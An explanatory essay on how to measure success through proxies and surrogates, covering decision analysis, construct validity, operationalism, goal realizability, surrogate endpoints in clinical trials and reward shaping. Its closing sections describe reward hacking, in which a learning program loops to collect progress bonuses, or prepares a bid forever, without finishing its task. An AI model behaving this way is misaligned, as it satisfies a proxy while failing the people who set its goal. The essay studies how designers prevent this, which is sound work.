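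## Choosing the evidence that will count as success

Unlike the spam filter, someone who wants to run a profitable shop or a good school has to work out their objectives and then choose signals of whether they are meeting them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), who study how people make decisions, put objectives before measures. In their example, a manager's objectives may include profit, market share and reputation.

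Even a firm that exists to make money may need more than one measure. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, worked out what members of the consulting firm Woodward-Clyde Consultants wanted from its policies. He arrived at ten measures and combined them in a utility function, which gives every combination of results a single score. The members could then compare two policies even if one did better on some measures and worse on others. Keeney said that simple "dollars and cents answers" would not have been enough.

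### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

Decision analysts use the word *attribute* for a measure of how far someone has achieved an objective. A *natural* attribute follows directly from the objective, such as dollars for profit. A *constructed* attribute is a scale made up for the purpose. For example, a shop owner who wants goodwill could describe five levels of it, from "customers tell their friends to stay away" to "customers bring their friends," and judge which one fits. A *proxy* attribute measures something else related to the objective, such as the number of people who walk into the shop.

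Sometimes an objective has more than one natural measure. Someone who wants to reduce a health hazard could count deaths or years of life lost. A program that prevents ten deaths among people with eight years left to live saves more lives than one that prevents five deaths among people with sixty years left, but fewer years of life (80 versus 300). Choosing between the two measures means deciding whose deaths matter more, though it may look like a technical choice.

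With a proxy, people also have to judge how the proxy relates to what they want. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) cites an argument by Keeney and Howard Raiffa that it is complex to work out how much one values different levels of a proxy. Suppose an advertisement costs $100 and brings in 20 more visitors. To decide whether it is worthwhile, the shop owner has to guess how many will buy something. If one in ten buys an umbrella on which the shop makes $7, the visitors are worth $14 and the advertisement loses money, but an owner who just wants more visitors would still buy it.

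Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complain that people usually give too little thought to choosing attributes, and propose five requirements. An attribute should be *unambiguous*, so that each level clearly corresponds to a result. It should be *comprehensive*, covering the whole range of possible results, and *direct*, describing the result that people care about. It should be *operational*, which means that people can get the information and weigh it against other things they want. Finally, it should be *understandable* to whoever has to use it. Here is how cash, profit and final rank do on each:

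| Requirement | Cash in the till | Profit for the year | Final rank in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Yes, as a count of money | Once the owner decides how to value unsold stock | Once the rules settle which ruling is final |
| Comprehensive | No, because a till can be equally empty after a loss of $1,000 or $50,000 | Yes, because it can be negative | Mostly, though it hides how close the race was |
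| Direct | No | Yes, for an owner who wants to end up with more | Yes for the title, no for speed |
| Operational | Yes | Yes, with a ledger and a stock count | Yes, but perhaps months late |
| Understandable | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

Cash unconditionally meets three of the five requirements, and profit only two or three. But a designer can't just count how many requirements each measure meets, because being easy to read doesn't make up for measuring the wrong thing.

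To judge whether an attribute is direct, people need some idea of the objective that doesn't depend on the attribute. Accountants can define profit, but there is no definition of a good school or an anxious person that everyone accepts, so there is no standard to compare a measure with.

### Judging a measure without a standard

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality. An employer who uses a test with wooden blocks to predict job performance can check it by seeing whether high scorers turn out to be good workers. A teacher can check a spelling test by asking whether its words are a fair sample of the words pupils should know. Neither method works for a test of anxiety, because no single observable result is anxiety itself and there is no agreed list to sample from.

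In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to check tests of a *construct*, their term for a quality that psychologists postulate in people and expect test results to reflect. A construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores behave as those laws predict the construct would.

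They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure how much students care about academic success, since those who care most would sweat most at the news. To tell which, the investigator looks for cases where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

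In the example, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and at 0.55 with how much a painful electric shock disrupts the student's thinking. Neither result has much to do with academic ambition. The scores also barely correlate with social class or career aims, though they probably would if the test measured ambition. Cronbach and Meehl think an investigator with this evidence could be fairly confident that the test measures anxiety, provided the current theory of anxiety can account for all of it.

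An investigator can also try to change the scores, for example by coaching pupils. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test results, the test may well be measuring intellectual ability. If only the test results improve, the test is a poor measure of ability, even if scores closely matched schoolwork before.

A measure can agree too closely with the evidence used to check it. Children's mental ability increases with age, so an item on an intelligence test should correlate somewhat with age. But Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of an item with a correlation of 0.95 among schoolchildren, because such an item would measure little besides age.

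"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" recommends estimating how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a test meant to measure creativity has a correlation of 0.40 with an arithmetic test. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with performance on a puzzle that calls for creativity, about 36% of the variation may reflect creativity. The share that reflects creativity then seems to lie between 36% and 84%, though the lower figure is tentative because the puzzle may also measure other things.

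A better measure may eventually replace the one people first used to check it. People first judged temperature by feel. They then found that mercury expands when things feel hotter, that different observers agree on a thermometer's reading, and that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. Later, a theory of heat explained the expansion. Now a person who feels cold in a room at 80 degrees suspects a fever, not a broken thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl describe this process as lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way."

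The same approach can test a shop's profit figure. A profitable shop should usually be able to pay its suppliers without new loans, and its owner should be able to take some money out without running down the stock. If the books show a large profit but the owner keeps borrowing to pay the rent, the books may be wrong. But a profitable shop may also borrow because it is growing fast, so the owner has to find out why the shop needs the loans before concluding that the books are wrong.

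That ambiguity is a general weakness of the method. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge that when two measures of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either measure or in the idea of the construct. Smith notes in *On construct validity* that validating a measure of something inferred involves testing a theory. An investigator with a weak theory therefore has little to test the measure against. According to Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019), it is unclear which criteria a measure has to meet to have construct validity. If so, a psychologist could report a few convenient correlations and call the measure valid.

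People also have to agree on what the construct means. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Chicago's housing officials would have had the same trouble with a measure of good housing, because they didn't agree on what the measure should predict.

### Defining the concept by the measurement

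Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, had proposed a way to avoid these arguments. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations," meaning the steps people take to measure it. On this view, called operationalism, length is whatever one gets by laying a ruler along an object. Distance measured by timing a beam of light is strictly a different concept, though Bridgman allowed both to be called "length" if the two methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be used.

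The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces this view partly to Bridgman's laboratory. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down, so he had to find new ways to measure them before he could know what he had achieved. He was also troubled that physicists before Einstein had talked about two distant events happening "at the same time" without specifying how anyone could tell. He thought they would have avoided the confusion if they had asked how to tell from the start.

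Operationalism helps with vague goals for the same reason. A manager who has to write down the steps for measuring "customer satisfaction" may discover that two departments mean different things by it, or that nobody can carry out the steps. People who follow the same written procedure should get roughly the same answer, even if they disagree about what satisfaction is.

But if the procedure defines the concept, nobody can ask whether the procedure measures it well. An owner who defines profit as the cash in the till can't be wrong about profit, even if the cash is borrowed. The psychologist Edward Tolman used the time since an animal's last feeding as an operational measure of hunger. Cronbach and Meehl object that a theorist who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food can't accept this as a definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

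The philosopher Carl Hempel worried that a separate concept for every method of measurement would leave science with endless concepts of length and temperature, and no simple account of how they fit together. B. F. Skinner was sympathetic to operational definitions in psychology, but wrote that Bridgman's original statement "cannot be taken literally," in a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*. Bridgman later admitted that the statement went too far when people took it out of context.

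The potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which would have melted any ordinary thermometer. He knew that clay shrinks at high temperatures, and assumed that it shrinks in proportion to the heat. When he converted his clay scale to Fahrenheit, his air furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Daniell objected that silver melts very soon after it becomes bright red, whereas Wedgwood's figures put its melting point four and a half times higher than red heat. Nor did melting silver take enough fuel to suggest such a jump. A strict operationalist would have accepted the clay scale because it had its own procedure, but Daniell could challenge it without a better thermometer because people already knew a good deal about what heat does.

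Operationalism fits goals that somebody has the authority to define by a procedure, such as winning a bet on a horse race in Kentucky. For most other goals, it seems better to write down an exact procedure but be willing to change it when it conflicts with what people know about the goal. The second generation of operationists in psychology took much the same position. They used operational definitions as provisional research tools and didn't expect a procedure to capture a concept's whole meaning.

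### Giving an agent a goal it can check

A good measure is no use to an agent that can't read it. Software engineers have studied this problem in dividing up the work of a system among people, programs and devices, all of which they call agents. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002), describe each agent by the variables it can monitor and the variables it can control. A goal is *realizable* by an agent if some program for the agent would allow all the histories that satisfy the goal and no others:

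$$\mathrm{RUN}(\text{agent})=\mathrm{HIST}(\text{goal}).$$

They show that a goal is unrealizable exactly when at least one of these five conditions holds:

1. The goal depends on something that the agent can neither monitor nor control.
2. The goal requires the agent to control something that it can't.
3. The agent would have to act now on facts about the future, such as opening a railroad gate whenever no train is going to arrive in the next few minutes.
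4. Outside circumstances can make the goal impossible.
5. The goal has no deadline, so the agent can put it off forever without ever having failed.

"Make money" could meet all five conditions for a program that orders a shop's stock and keeps its books. The program can't detect rust in a sealed box, can't make customers buy, and would have to order only what will later sell. There may be no demand for umbrellas that year. If the goal has no deadline, a program that has made nothing so far could still make money later.

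Because the definition uses an equals sign, a goal can count as unrealizable even if an agent could always satisfy it. Suppose a controller has to switch on a pump whenever the water in a mine is high, but can't monitor the water. It could leave the pump on all the time and never violate the goal. Letier and van Lamsweerde still call the goal unrealizable, because it allows the pump to be off when the water is low and this controller would never turn it off. Their result therefore doesn't show that an agent must fail at a goal it can't check. Sometimes the agent can succeed by doing more than the goal requires. For example, a bank that can't tell who will repay can avoid bad loans by making no loans.

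One remedy is to give the agent access to the missing fact. Another is to replace the fact with a signal and make a different agent responsible for keeping the signal accurate. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's example, an autopilot should enable reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, when the plane is moving along the runway. The autopilot can't monitor this movement directly, so they replace "moving on the runway" with "wheels turning," and then with an electrical pulse from a wheel sensor. The autopilot can achieve the resulting goal of enabling reverse thrust when it receives the pulse. The sensor has an *accuracy goal* of sending the pulse when and only when the wheels are turning.

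That leaves the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. On a wet runway, a plane may slide on a film of water without its wheels turning. The sensor would then send no pulse and the autopilot would do nothing. Both devices would have met their own goals, but the plane would have no reverse thrust. Writing down the assumption at least lets an engineer notice that it is false.

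The same paper applies these methods to a system for dispatching ambulances in London. The system should mobilize an available ambulance within three minutes of an urgent call, and that ambulance should be able to reach the scene within 11 minutes. The dispatching program can't detect where the incident is, where the ambulances are or which are available. Letier and van Lamsweerde therefore have a control assistant enter the incident's location on a form. They also add records of each ambulance's location and availability. Keeping the form and the records accurate becomes a separate goal. In their view, writers on formal specification often neglect such accuracy goals, though these have played a part in many serious accidents that people blamed on poor specifications.

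The program also can't make an ambulance crew set off, so the engineers add a *milestone*: the program has to issue an order, which the crew then has to obey. Similarly, a program that monitors a hospital patient can't make a nurse come to the bed, but it can raise an alarm when the patient's pulse becomes dangerous. If it always does so, and a nurse responds to every alarm, the patient will get a visit whenever there is danger. The program is responsible for the alarm and the nurse for the visit, so a program that raised every alarm on time would meet its goal even if the nurses had stopped responding.

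Letier and van Lamsweerde also list milestones as a remedy when an agent can't monitor a fact. A shop owner who can't yet tell whether the year will be profitable could check in June whether sales have covered the rent so far. This helps only if shops that cover their rent by June tend to end the year in profit, which somebody also has to check.

Letier and van Lamsweerde report that these methods let them build large diagrams of goals significantly faster than before, though they were judging their own methods. The methods generate alternative designs but don't help engineers choose between them. An accuracy goal that requires a record to match the facts at all times is hard to meet. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) warn in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that engineers often end up with goals and assumptions that are "too ideal" and sometimes fail in practice.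 A designer can allow for some error or delay in the records, but then needs a way to decide how far to trust them.

### Putting several cues together

An agent can treat an imperfect signal as evidence that success is more or less likely. Suppose that 20% of the shops in a town are profitable. Cash rises over the year in 90% of the profitable shops and 50% of the unprofitable ones, sometimes because they have borrowed or sold off stock. Among the profitable shops, 95% have audited accounts that show a profit and have the auditor's full approval, compared with 10% of the unprofitable ones.

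In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such shops, 200 are profitable and 800 are not. Cash has risen in 180 of the profitable shops and 400 of the unprofitable ones, so a shop whose cash has risen has a 180 in 580 chance of being profitable, or 31%. Of the shops whose cash has risen, 171 of the profitable ones (95%) and 40 of the unprofitable ones (10%) also have clean accounts. A shop with both risen cash and clean accounts therefore has a 171 in 211 chance of being profitable, or 81%.

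It is quicker to calculate this with odds, the chance that the shop is profitable divided by the chance that it isn't. Each cue multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two likelihoods:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.9}{0.5}\times\frac{0.95}{0.10}=0.25\times1.8\times9.5\approx4.28,$$

and odds of 4.28 correspond to a probability of $4.28/5.28$, or 81%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each cue adds a fixed amount of evidence. The accounts count for much more than the cash because unprofitable shops seldom have clean accounts but often have rising cash.

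The result also depends on the share of shops that are profitable. In a town where half are, the odds would start at 1 and end at 17.1, so a shop with the same two cues would be 94% likely to be profitable.

The calculation assumes that the cues are independent among profitable shops and among unprofitable ones, which may not be true. A hidden loan raises a shop's cash, and it may also mislead the auditor. Suppose clean accounts still turn up in 80 of the 800 unprofitable shops, but all 80 are among the 400 whose cash has risen. The chance that a shop with both cues is profitable is then 171 out of 251, or 68%. Each cue on its own is as reliable as before, but together they are weaker evidence because they tend to be wrong about the same shops.

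Correlation between two cues can also make them stronger evidence together. If auditors look for hidden loans whenever cash has risen, perhaps only 20 of the 400 unprofitable shops with rising cash will get clean accounts. The chance of profit for a shop with both cues would then be 171 out of 191, or about 90%. In general, the second ratio should compare how often clean accounts occur in profitable and unprofitable shops *that already have rising cash*.

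The worst case is a cue that repeats another. Suppose ten people tell a shop's owner that cash has risen, but they all read the same bank statement. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 ten times would make the shop seem 99% likely to be profitable, when the right answer is still 31%. Psychologists therefore distinguish agreement among similar tests, which may share a fault, from agreement among tests that work in different ways.

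### When to stop checking

Whether 81% is enough depends on what the mistakes would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent has achieved its goal, $F$ the cost of a false success, and $M$ the cost of a missed success. If the agent stops, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)F$. If it carries on, the expected cost is $pM$. Stopping is cheaper when

$$(1-p)F<pM,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

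Suppose the umbrella seller will lose $900 if she closes her stall wrongly believing she has met her target, and $100 if she carries on after meeting it. She should stop only if the probability that she has met it is above $900/(900+100)=0.9$. At a probability of 81%, stopping has an expected cost of about $171 and carrying on costs about $81, so she should keep checking. When she actually closed her stall, she treated the ledger as certain and made no allowance for a missing bill.

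If the seriousness of the two mistakes were swapped, so that stopping too late was worse than stopping too early, the threshold would be only 0.1, and an agent that started with a 20% chance of success should stop before looking at any cues. A cook frying a thin piece of fish is in a similar position, because undercooked fish can go back on the heat but overcooking can't be reversed.

A further check is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. Suppose an inspector who checks the suppliers' statements approves 90% of profitable shops and 25% of unprofitable ones, whatever the other cues show. Of the 211 shops with both earlier cues, the inspector would approve about 154 that are profitable and 10 that are not. A shop that passes is therefore 94% likely to be profitable, which is enough to stop checking.

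Without the inspection, all 211 owners would carry on, at a cost of $100 for each of the 171 profitable shops, or $17,100. With it, the owners who pass would stop, and 10 of them would lose $900 each. The others would carry on, including about 17 with profitable shops, at $100 each. The total would be about $10,700, so the inspection is worth up to the average saving of about $30 per shop. A single further cue with the same likelihoods as rising cash would raise the probability that a shop is profitable only to 88%. The owner would carry on either way, so the cue would be worth nothing on its own.

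If the likelihoods are right, at least 90% of the shops whose owners stop at this threshold will be profitable, however many checks each owner makes. This holds only if owners also count the unfavorable results, because an owner who keeps asking for opinions and counts only the good ones will eventually pass any threshold.

Counting the same evidence twice can have the same effect. Suppose an owner who has already seen rising cash and clean accounts then looks at the bank statement and the cash book. Both record the same rise in cash, but the owner treats them as two new cues. The owner's estimate goes from 81% to 93%, and the owner stops checking without having learned anything new.

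## Early signs of a success that comes late

A shop owner who wants to end the year in profit has to set June's prices before she sees December's accounts, so she has to rely on something she can measure in June, such as sales. Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment is supposed to prevent deaths that may be years away. Their term for an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is *surrogate*.

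An early measurement can correlate with the outcome and still be misleading. Suppose a shop buys umbrellas for $5 each, sells them for $10 and pays $1,000 a month in rent. In a month it sells 400, taking in $4,000 and making a profit of $1,000. The owner then cuts the price to $6.25 and sells 960 the next month. The shop takes in $6,000 but makes a profit of only $200. If the bills arrive a few weeks after the sales figures, the price cut will look like a success until then.

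She might not have spotted the problem in records from similar shops. Profit is always half of sales minus $1,000 at shops that charge $10, and a fifth of sales minus $1,000 at shops that charge $6.25. Sales predict profit perfectly within each group, but choosing a price by sales would lead her to the wrong one.

### What a surrogate has to capture

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for an outcome if a valid test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the measurement is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome. In practice, this mainly requires that once researchers know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells them nothing more about the outcome. If $W$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome, then

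$$P(Y\mid S,W)=P(Y\mid S).$$

Prentice stated the condition for the rate at which patients die or fall ill at each moment, given their surrogate measurements up to then. The umbrella shop's sales don't meet the condition, because $6,000 in sales yields a profit of $2,000 at the higher price and $200 at the lower one.

The surrogate also has to help predict the outcome. Otherwise a treatment could change the surrogate without changing the outcome. Prentice also had to rule out treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out and leave the average risk unchanged.

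Whether a measurement is a surrogate depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. In Prentice's example, smoking records might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer when researchers compare educational programs that work by getting people to smoke less. The records would be useless for comparing drugs meant to prevent cancer in some other way. Similarly, sales may be a good surrogate when the umbrella seller compares two window displays, which don't change her profit on each umbrella, but a bad one when she compares two prices.

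Even for a fixed set of treatments, a measurement that qualifies can be hard to find. Researchers who want to evaluate breast cancer screening without waiting for deaths could count diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead. For Prentice's condition to hold, the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. It also has to be narrow enough that women with such a diagnosis are equally likely to die whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

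Researchers who have data on both the surrogate and the outcome can test the condition by checking whether screening still predicts death among women with the same diagnosis. But they have to wait for the deaths in at least one study, so the surrogate saves time only in later ones.

### The surrogate paradox

The price cut raised sales, and higher sales at a given price mean higher profit, yet the price cut reduced profit. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) call this kind of result a *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment has a positive effect on a surrogate, which has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. They show that this can happen even when the surrogate meets criteria that statisticians had already proposed.

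One reason is that the surrogate and the outcome may have an unmeasured common cause. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the paradox to such causes. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria leaves them out. Patients who happen to have the same surrogate value may differ in other ways, so comparing them is not equivalent to holding the surrogate fixed by experiment.

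*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions that VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. An umbrella seller could ask them too:

1. Could the action harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate? The price cut did, by reducing the profit on each umbrella.
2. Could the surrogate and the outcome go together only because something else affects both? Shops near a station may have both many visitors and high profits because commuters get caught in the rain. An owner elsewhere who attracts visitors with free coffee may gain nothing and have to pay for the coffee.
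3. Could the action improve the surrogate for some people, while the surrogate affects the outcome for others?

Finally, an action can make an early sign of success more common while making success itself less common. Suppose 100 shops would all make a profit this year, 40 after a good June and 60 after a poor one. They all run the same advertisement. It gives the 60 shops a good June, but they would have made a profit anyway. It puts off regular customers at the other 40, which then have a poor June and end the year with a loss. The number of shops with a good June rises from 40 to 60, while the number in profit falls from 100 to 60. This happens even though a better June never reduces any shop's profit and the advertisement does harm only through June sales.

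An owner who can answer "probably not" to all three questions has more reason to trust the surrogate, but the answers depend on judgment. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test, because they involve only observed data.

### A trial in which the early sign was wrong

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die of heart problems, and by the 1980s several drugs could suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them also prevented deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour.

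The researchers first gave the patients drugs to see whether their extra beats would stop. If a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, they randomly assigned that patient to take either that drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate while taking a drug.

The researchers stopped the part of the trial that tested two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count after an average of ten months:

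| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent.

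*Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) discusses several possible explanations for the harm. The drugs slow the electrical impulse that makes the heart contract, which may make it easier for the impulse to travel in a circle and set off the same tissue again. Some patients may have later developed a poor blood supply to the heart or accumulated high levels of the drug. Whatever the explanation, more monitoring for extra beats would not have revealed that the drugs were dangerous overall. The researchers discovered the danger by comparing deaths among patients on the drugs with deaths in a placebo group.

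A later part of the trial found similar results for a third drug, moricizine. In 1989, the year of the trial's first report, Prentice warned that a measurement such as blood pressure could fail as a surrogate if a treatment affected deaths in ways the measurement didn't capture.

People can also generalize too far from a surrogate's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the trial's findings to patients with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence. The trial showed that suppressing extra beats was a bad guide to how these drugs affect patients who have had a heart attack, but it didn't measure how flecainide affects people who have never had one.

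### Combining several early measurements

Two measurements may show an effect that one would not. The umbrella seller was misled because she looked only at sales. Had she also checked her margin, the profit before rent on each dollar of sales, she would have seen it fall from 50 cents to 20. A shop with $6,000 in sales, a margin of 20 cents per dollar and $1,000 in rent makes $200, whether or not it has just cut its price. In this example, sales and margin together meet Prentice's condition, though sales alone do not.

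Athey, Chetty, Imbens and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a general method for combining early measurements. It needs one set of records that contains both early measurements and the late outcome, and an experiment for which only the early measurements are available so far. The researcher uses the records to predict the outcome from the early measurements:

$$I(s)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s],$$

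where $S$ now stands for the whole list of early measurements. The researcher then calculates this index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated effect of the treatment is the average index among treated people minus the average among untreated people.

Suppose that in the past, shops with strong spring sales made an average of $8,000 a year if they had many returning customers and $3,000 if they had few. If an advertising campaign gives shops with few returning customers many more, moving them into the first group, we can estimate before the year ends that it adds $5,000 per shop.

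The method rests on three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, as they should be after random assignment. Once researchers know the early measurements, knowing who was treated must not help them predict the outcome any better, which is Prentice's condition again. The early measurements must also predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the older records. An index built from rainy years could be badly wrong in a dry one, even if the campaign affected profit only through sales and returning customers.

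Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of employment data. They found that employment rates from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 35% smaller than when they used the long-term data directly. The method can be more precise because it leaves out later changes in employment that have nothing to do with the program.

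The result is encouraging, but predicting later employment from early employment is easier than predicting deaths from heartbeats. A training program can keep people out of work at first and help them later, but it is hard to imagine one that gets people jobs early and then reduces their employment as drastically as the heart drugs increased deaths.

### Leading before the finish

Competitors also want to know how they are doing before the result is final. On Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions, contestants submit predictions for cases whose correct answers are hidden. The site scores each submission on some of the cases and publishes a ranking during the competition, but the final ranking depends on the other cases.

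Contestants can submit many times, so they might fit their programs to chance patterns in the public cases. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar, Recht and colleagues compared public and final results from more than 100 Kaggle competitions. They were somewhat surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The public score is well suited to be a surrogate for the final score. The same program produces both sets of predictions, and if the organizers divide the cases at random, little could improve one score and harm the other. Relying on the public score would be riskier in a competition that used last year's cases for the public ranking and next year's for the final one.

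Reliable scores can still produce an unreliable ranking. Suppose two programs make the same predictions on 960 of 1,000 public cases. On the other 40, the leader is right 21 times and the runner-up 19 times. Two equally good programs would be at least this far apart in about seven out of eight such samples, so the lead is almost no evidence of who will win. Whoever tops a long list has probably also had some luck. A contestant who wants to build an accurate program can learn a lot from the public score, but one who wants to finish first learns much less from a narrow lead.

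### Rewarding progress without creating a loop

A surrogate helps someone choose between actions before the outcome is known. Designers of learning programs often go further and reward a program for early signs of progress, because a program rewarded only at the end may learn very slowly. But the program may then learn to collect the early rewards without finishing the task.

A robot might have to go from a start to a halfway point and then to a finish. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the finish, where the task ends. From the halfway point, it can also go back to the start. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, so going straight to the finish is worth $0.9\times10=9$.

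Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 whenever the robot moves from the start to halfway. Going straight to the finish is now worth 12. But the robot can also go back and forth forever, collecting the bonus on every second step, which is worth

$$3+3(0.9)^2+3(0.9)^4+\cdots=\frac{3}{1-0.81}\approx15.8.$$

The best policy under the new rewards is never to finish. A bonus of 2 would have been safe here, because the loop would be worth about 10.5 and finishing would be worth 11. But the designer would have to work this out for each task.

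Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which can be a guess at how promising the state is. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, it gets an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 0.9. If the robot moves to a more promising state it usually gains, and if it later goes back it has to return what it gained.

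The bonuses cancel when they are added up over a whole route. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$ and the second contributes $\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]$, so the two terms containing $\Phi(s_1)$ disappear. After $T$ steps, all that remains is

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the finish has a potential of zero, the total bonus for any route that ends there is $-\Phi(s_0)$. A route that goes on forever gets the same total, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. Every route from the same start therefore gets the same total bonus, so the best policy doesn't change.

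For the robot, the designer could set the potential to minus the number of steps left: −2 at the start, −1 halfway and 0 at the finish. Moving from the start to halfway then earns $0.9(-1)-(-2)=1.1$, moving on to the finish earns 1, and going back costs 0.8. Here is what three routes are worth:

| Route | Original reward | With a plain bonus of 3 | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
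| Straight to the finish | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Back to the start once, then to the finish | 7.3 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 15.8 | 2 |

The potential-based bonus adds exactly 2 to every route. The plain bonus adds more the longer the robot delays.

With a good potential, the robot can learn that going back is a mistake before it reaches the finish. If the designer sets the potential to the true value of each state, 9 at the start and 10 halfway, then each correct step earns a combined reward of zero and going back earns −1.9 right away. A designer who knew these values would hardly need the robot to learn, but a rough estimate, such as a chess program's score for a position, may still help. A poor estimate may slow learning down, but it can't change which policy is best.

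The theorem applies to any original reward, including a bad one. A program originally rewarded for sales will still aim for sales after the designer adds a potential-based bonus, even if the owner wanted profit.

### When a means becomes an end

A plain bonus for reaching the halfway point treats a means as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that doing this even slightly can ruin an agent's behavior. The paper's example has three states and can be told as a story about a building contractor. Each day the contractor waits, there is a small chance $\varepsilon$ of being invited to bid for a job. Preparing the bid takes a day and costs 1. The next day the contractor wins the job, worth $M$, and goes back to waiting. The contractor can instead keep preparing the same bid, at a cost of 1 a day.

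With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $M=100$, a contractor who always submits the bid waits 100 days on average, spends one day preparing and wins the next day. The contractor earns 99 every 102 days, or about 0.97 a day.

Suppose a designer gives a program the correct rewards, except that it gets 5 for each day it spends preparing a bid. If the program submits its bids, it collects 105 every 102 days, or about 1.03 a day. If it prepares the same bid forever, it collects 5 a day. The program therefore never submits the bid, and the contractor loses 1 a day, which is the worst possible result in this example.

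Marklund and colleagues give a precise meaning to confusing means with ends. Let $r(s)$ be the true reward in a state, and let $V(s)$ be its value, which also counts the rewards that the best policy can expect afterward, measured relative to the average. Preparing a bid has a reward of −1 but a high value, because a win comes next. A proxy reward *conflates* the two if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

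$$(1-\beta)r(s)+\beta V(s)$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. They prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the program will stay at the means forever if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. With the contractor's numbers, preparing a bid has a value about 97 higher than waiting, and any $\beta$ above about 2% is enough.

Potential-based bonuses avoid this because they reward changes in value. If a contractor begins and ends the day with the same unfinished bid, the bonus would be zero without discounting. The conflated reward is based on the value itself, so the contractor would receive it again every day.

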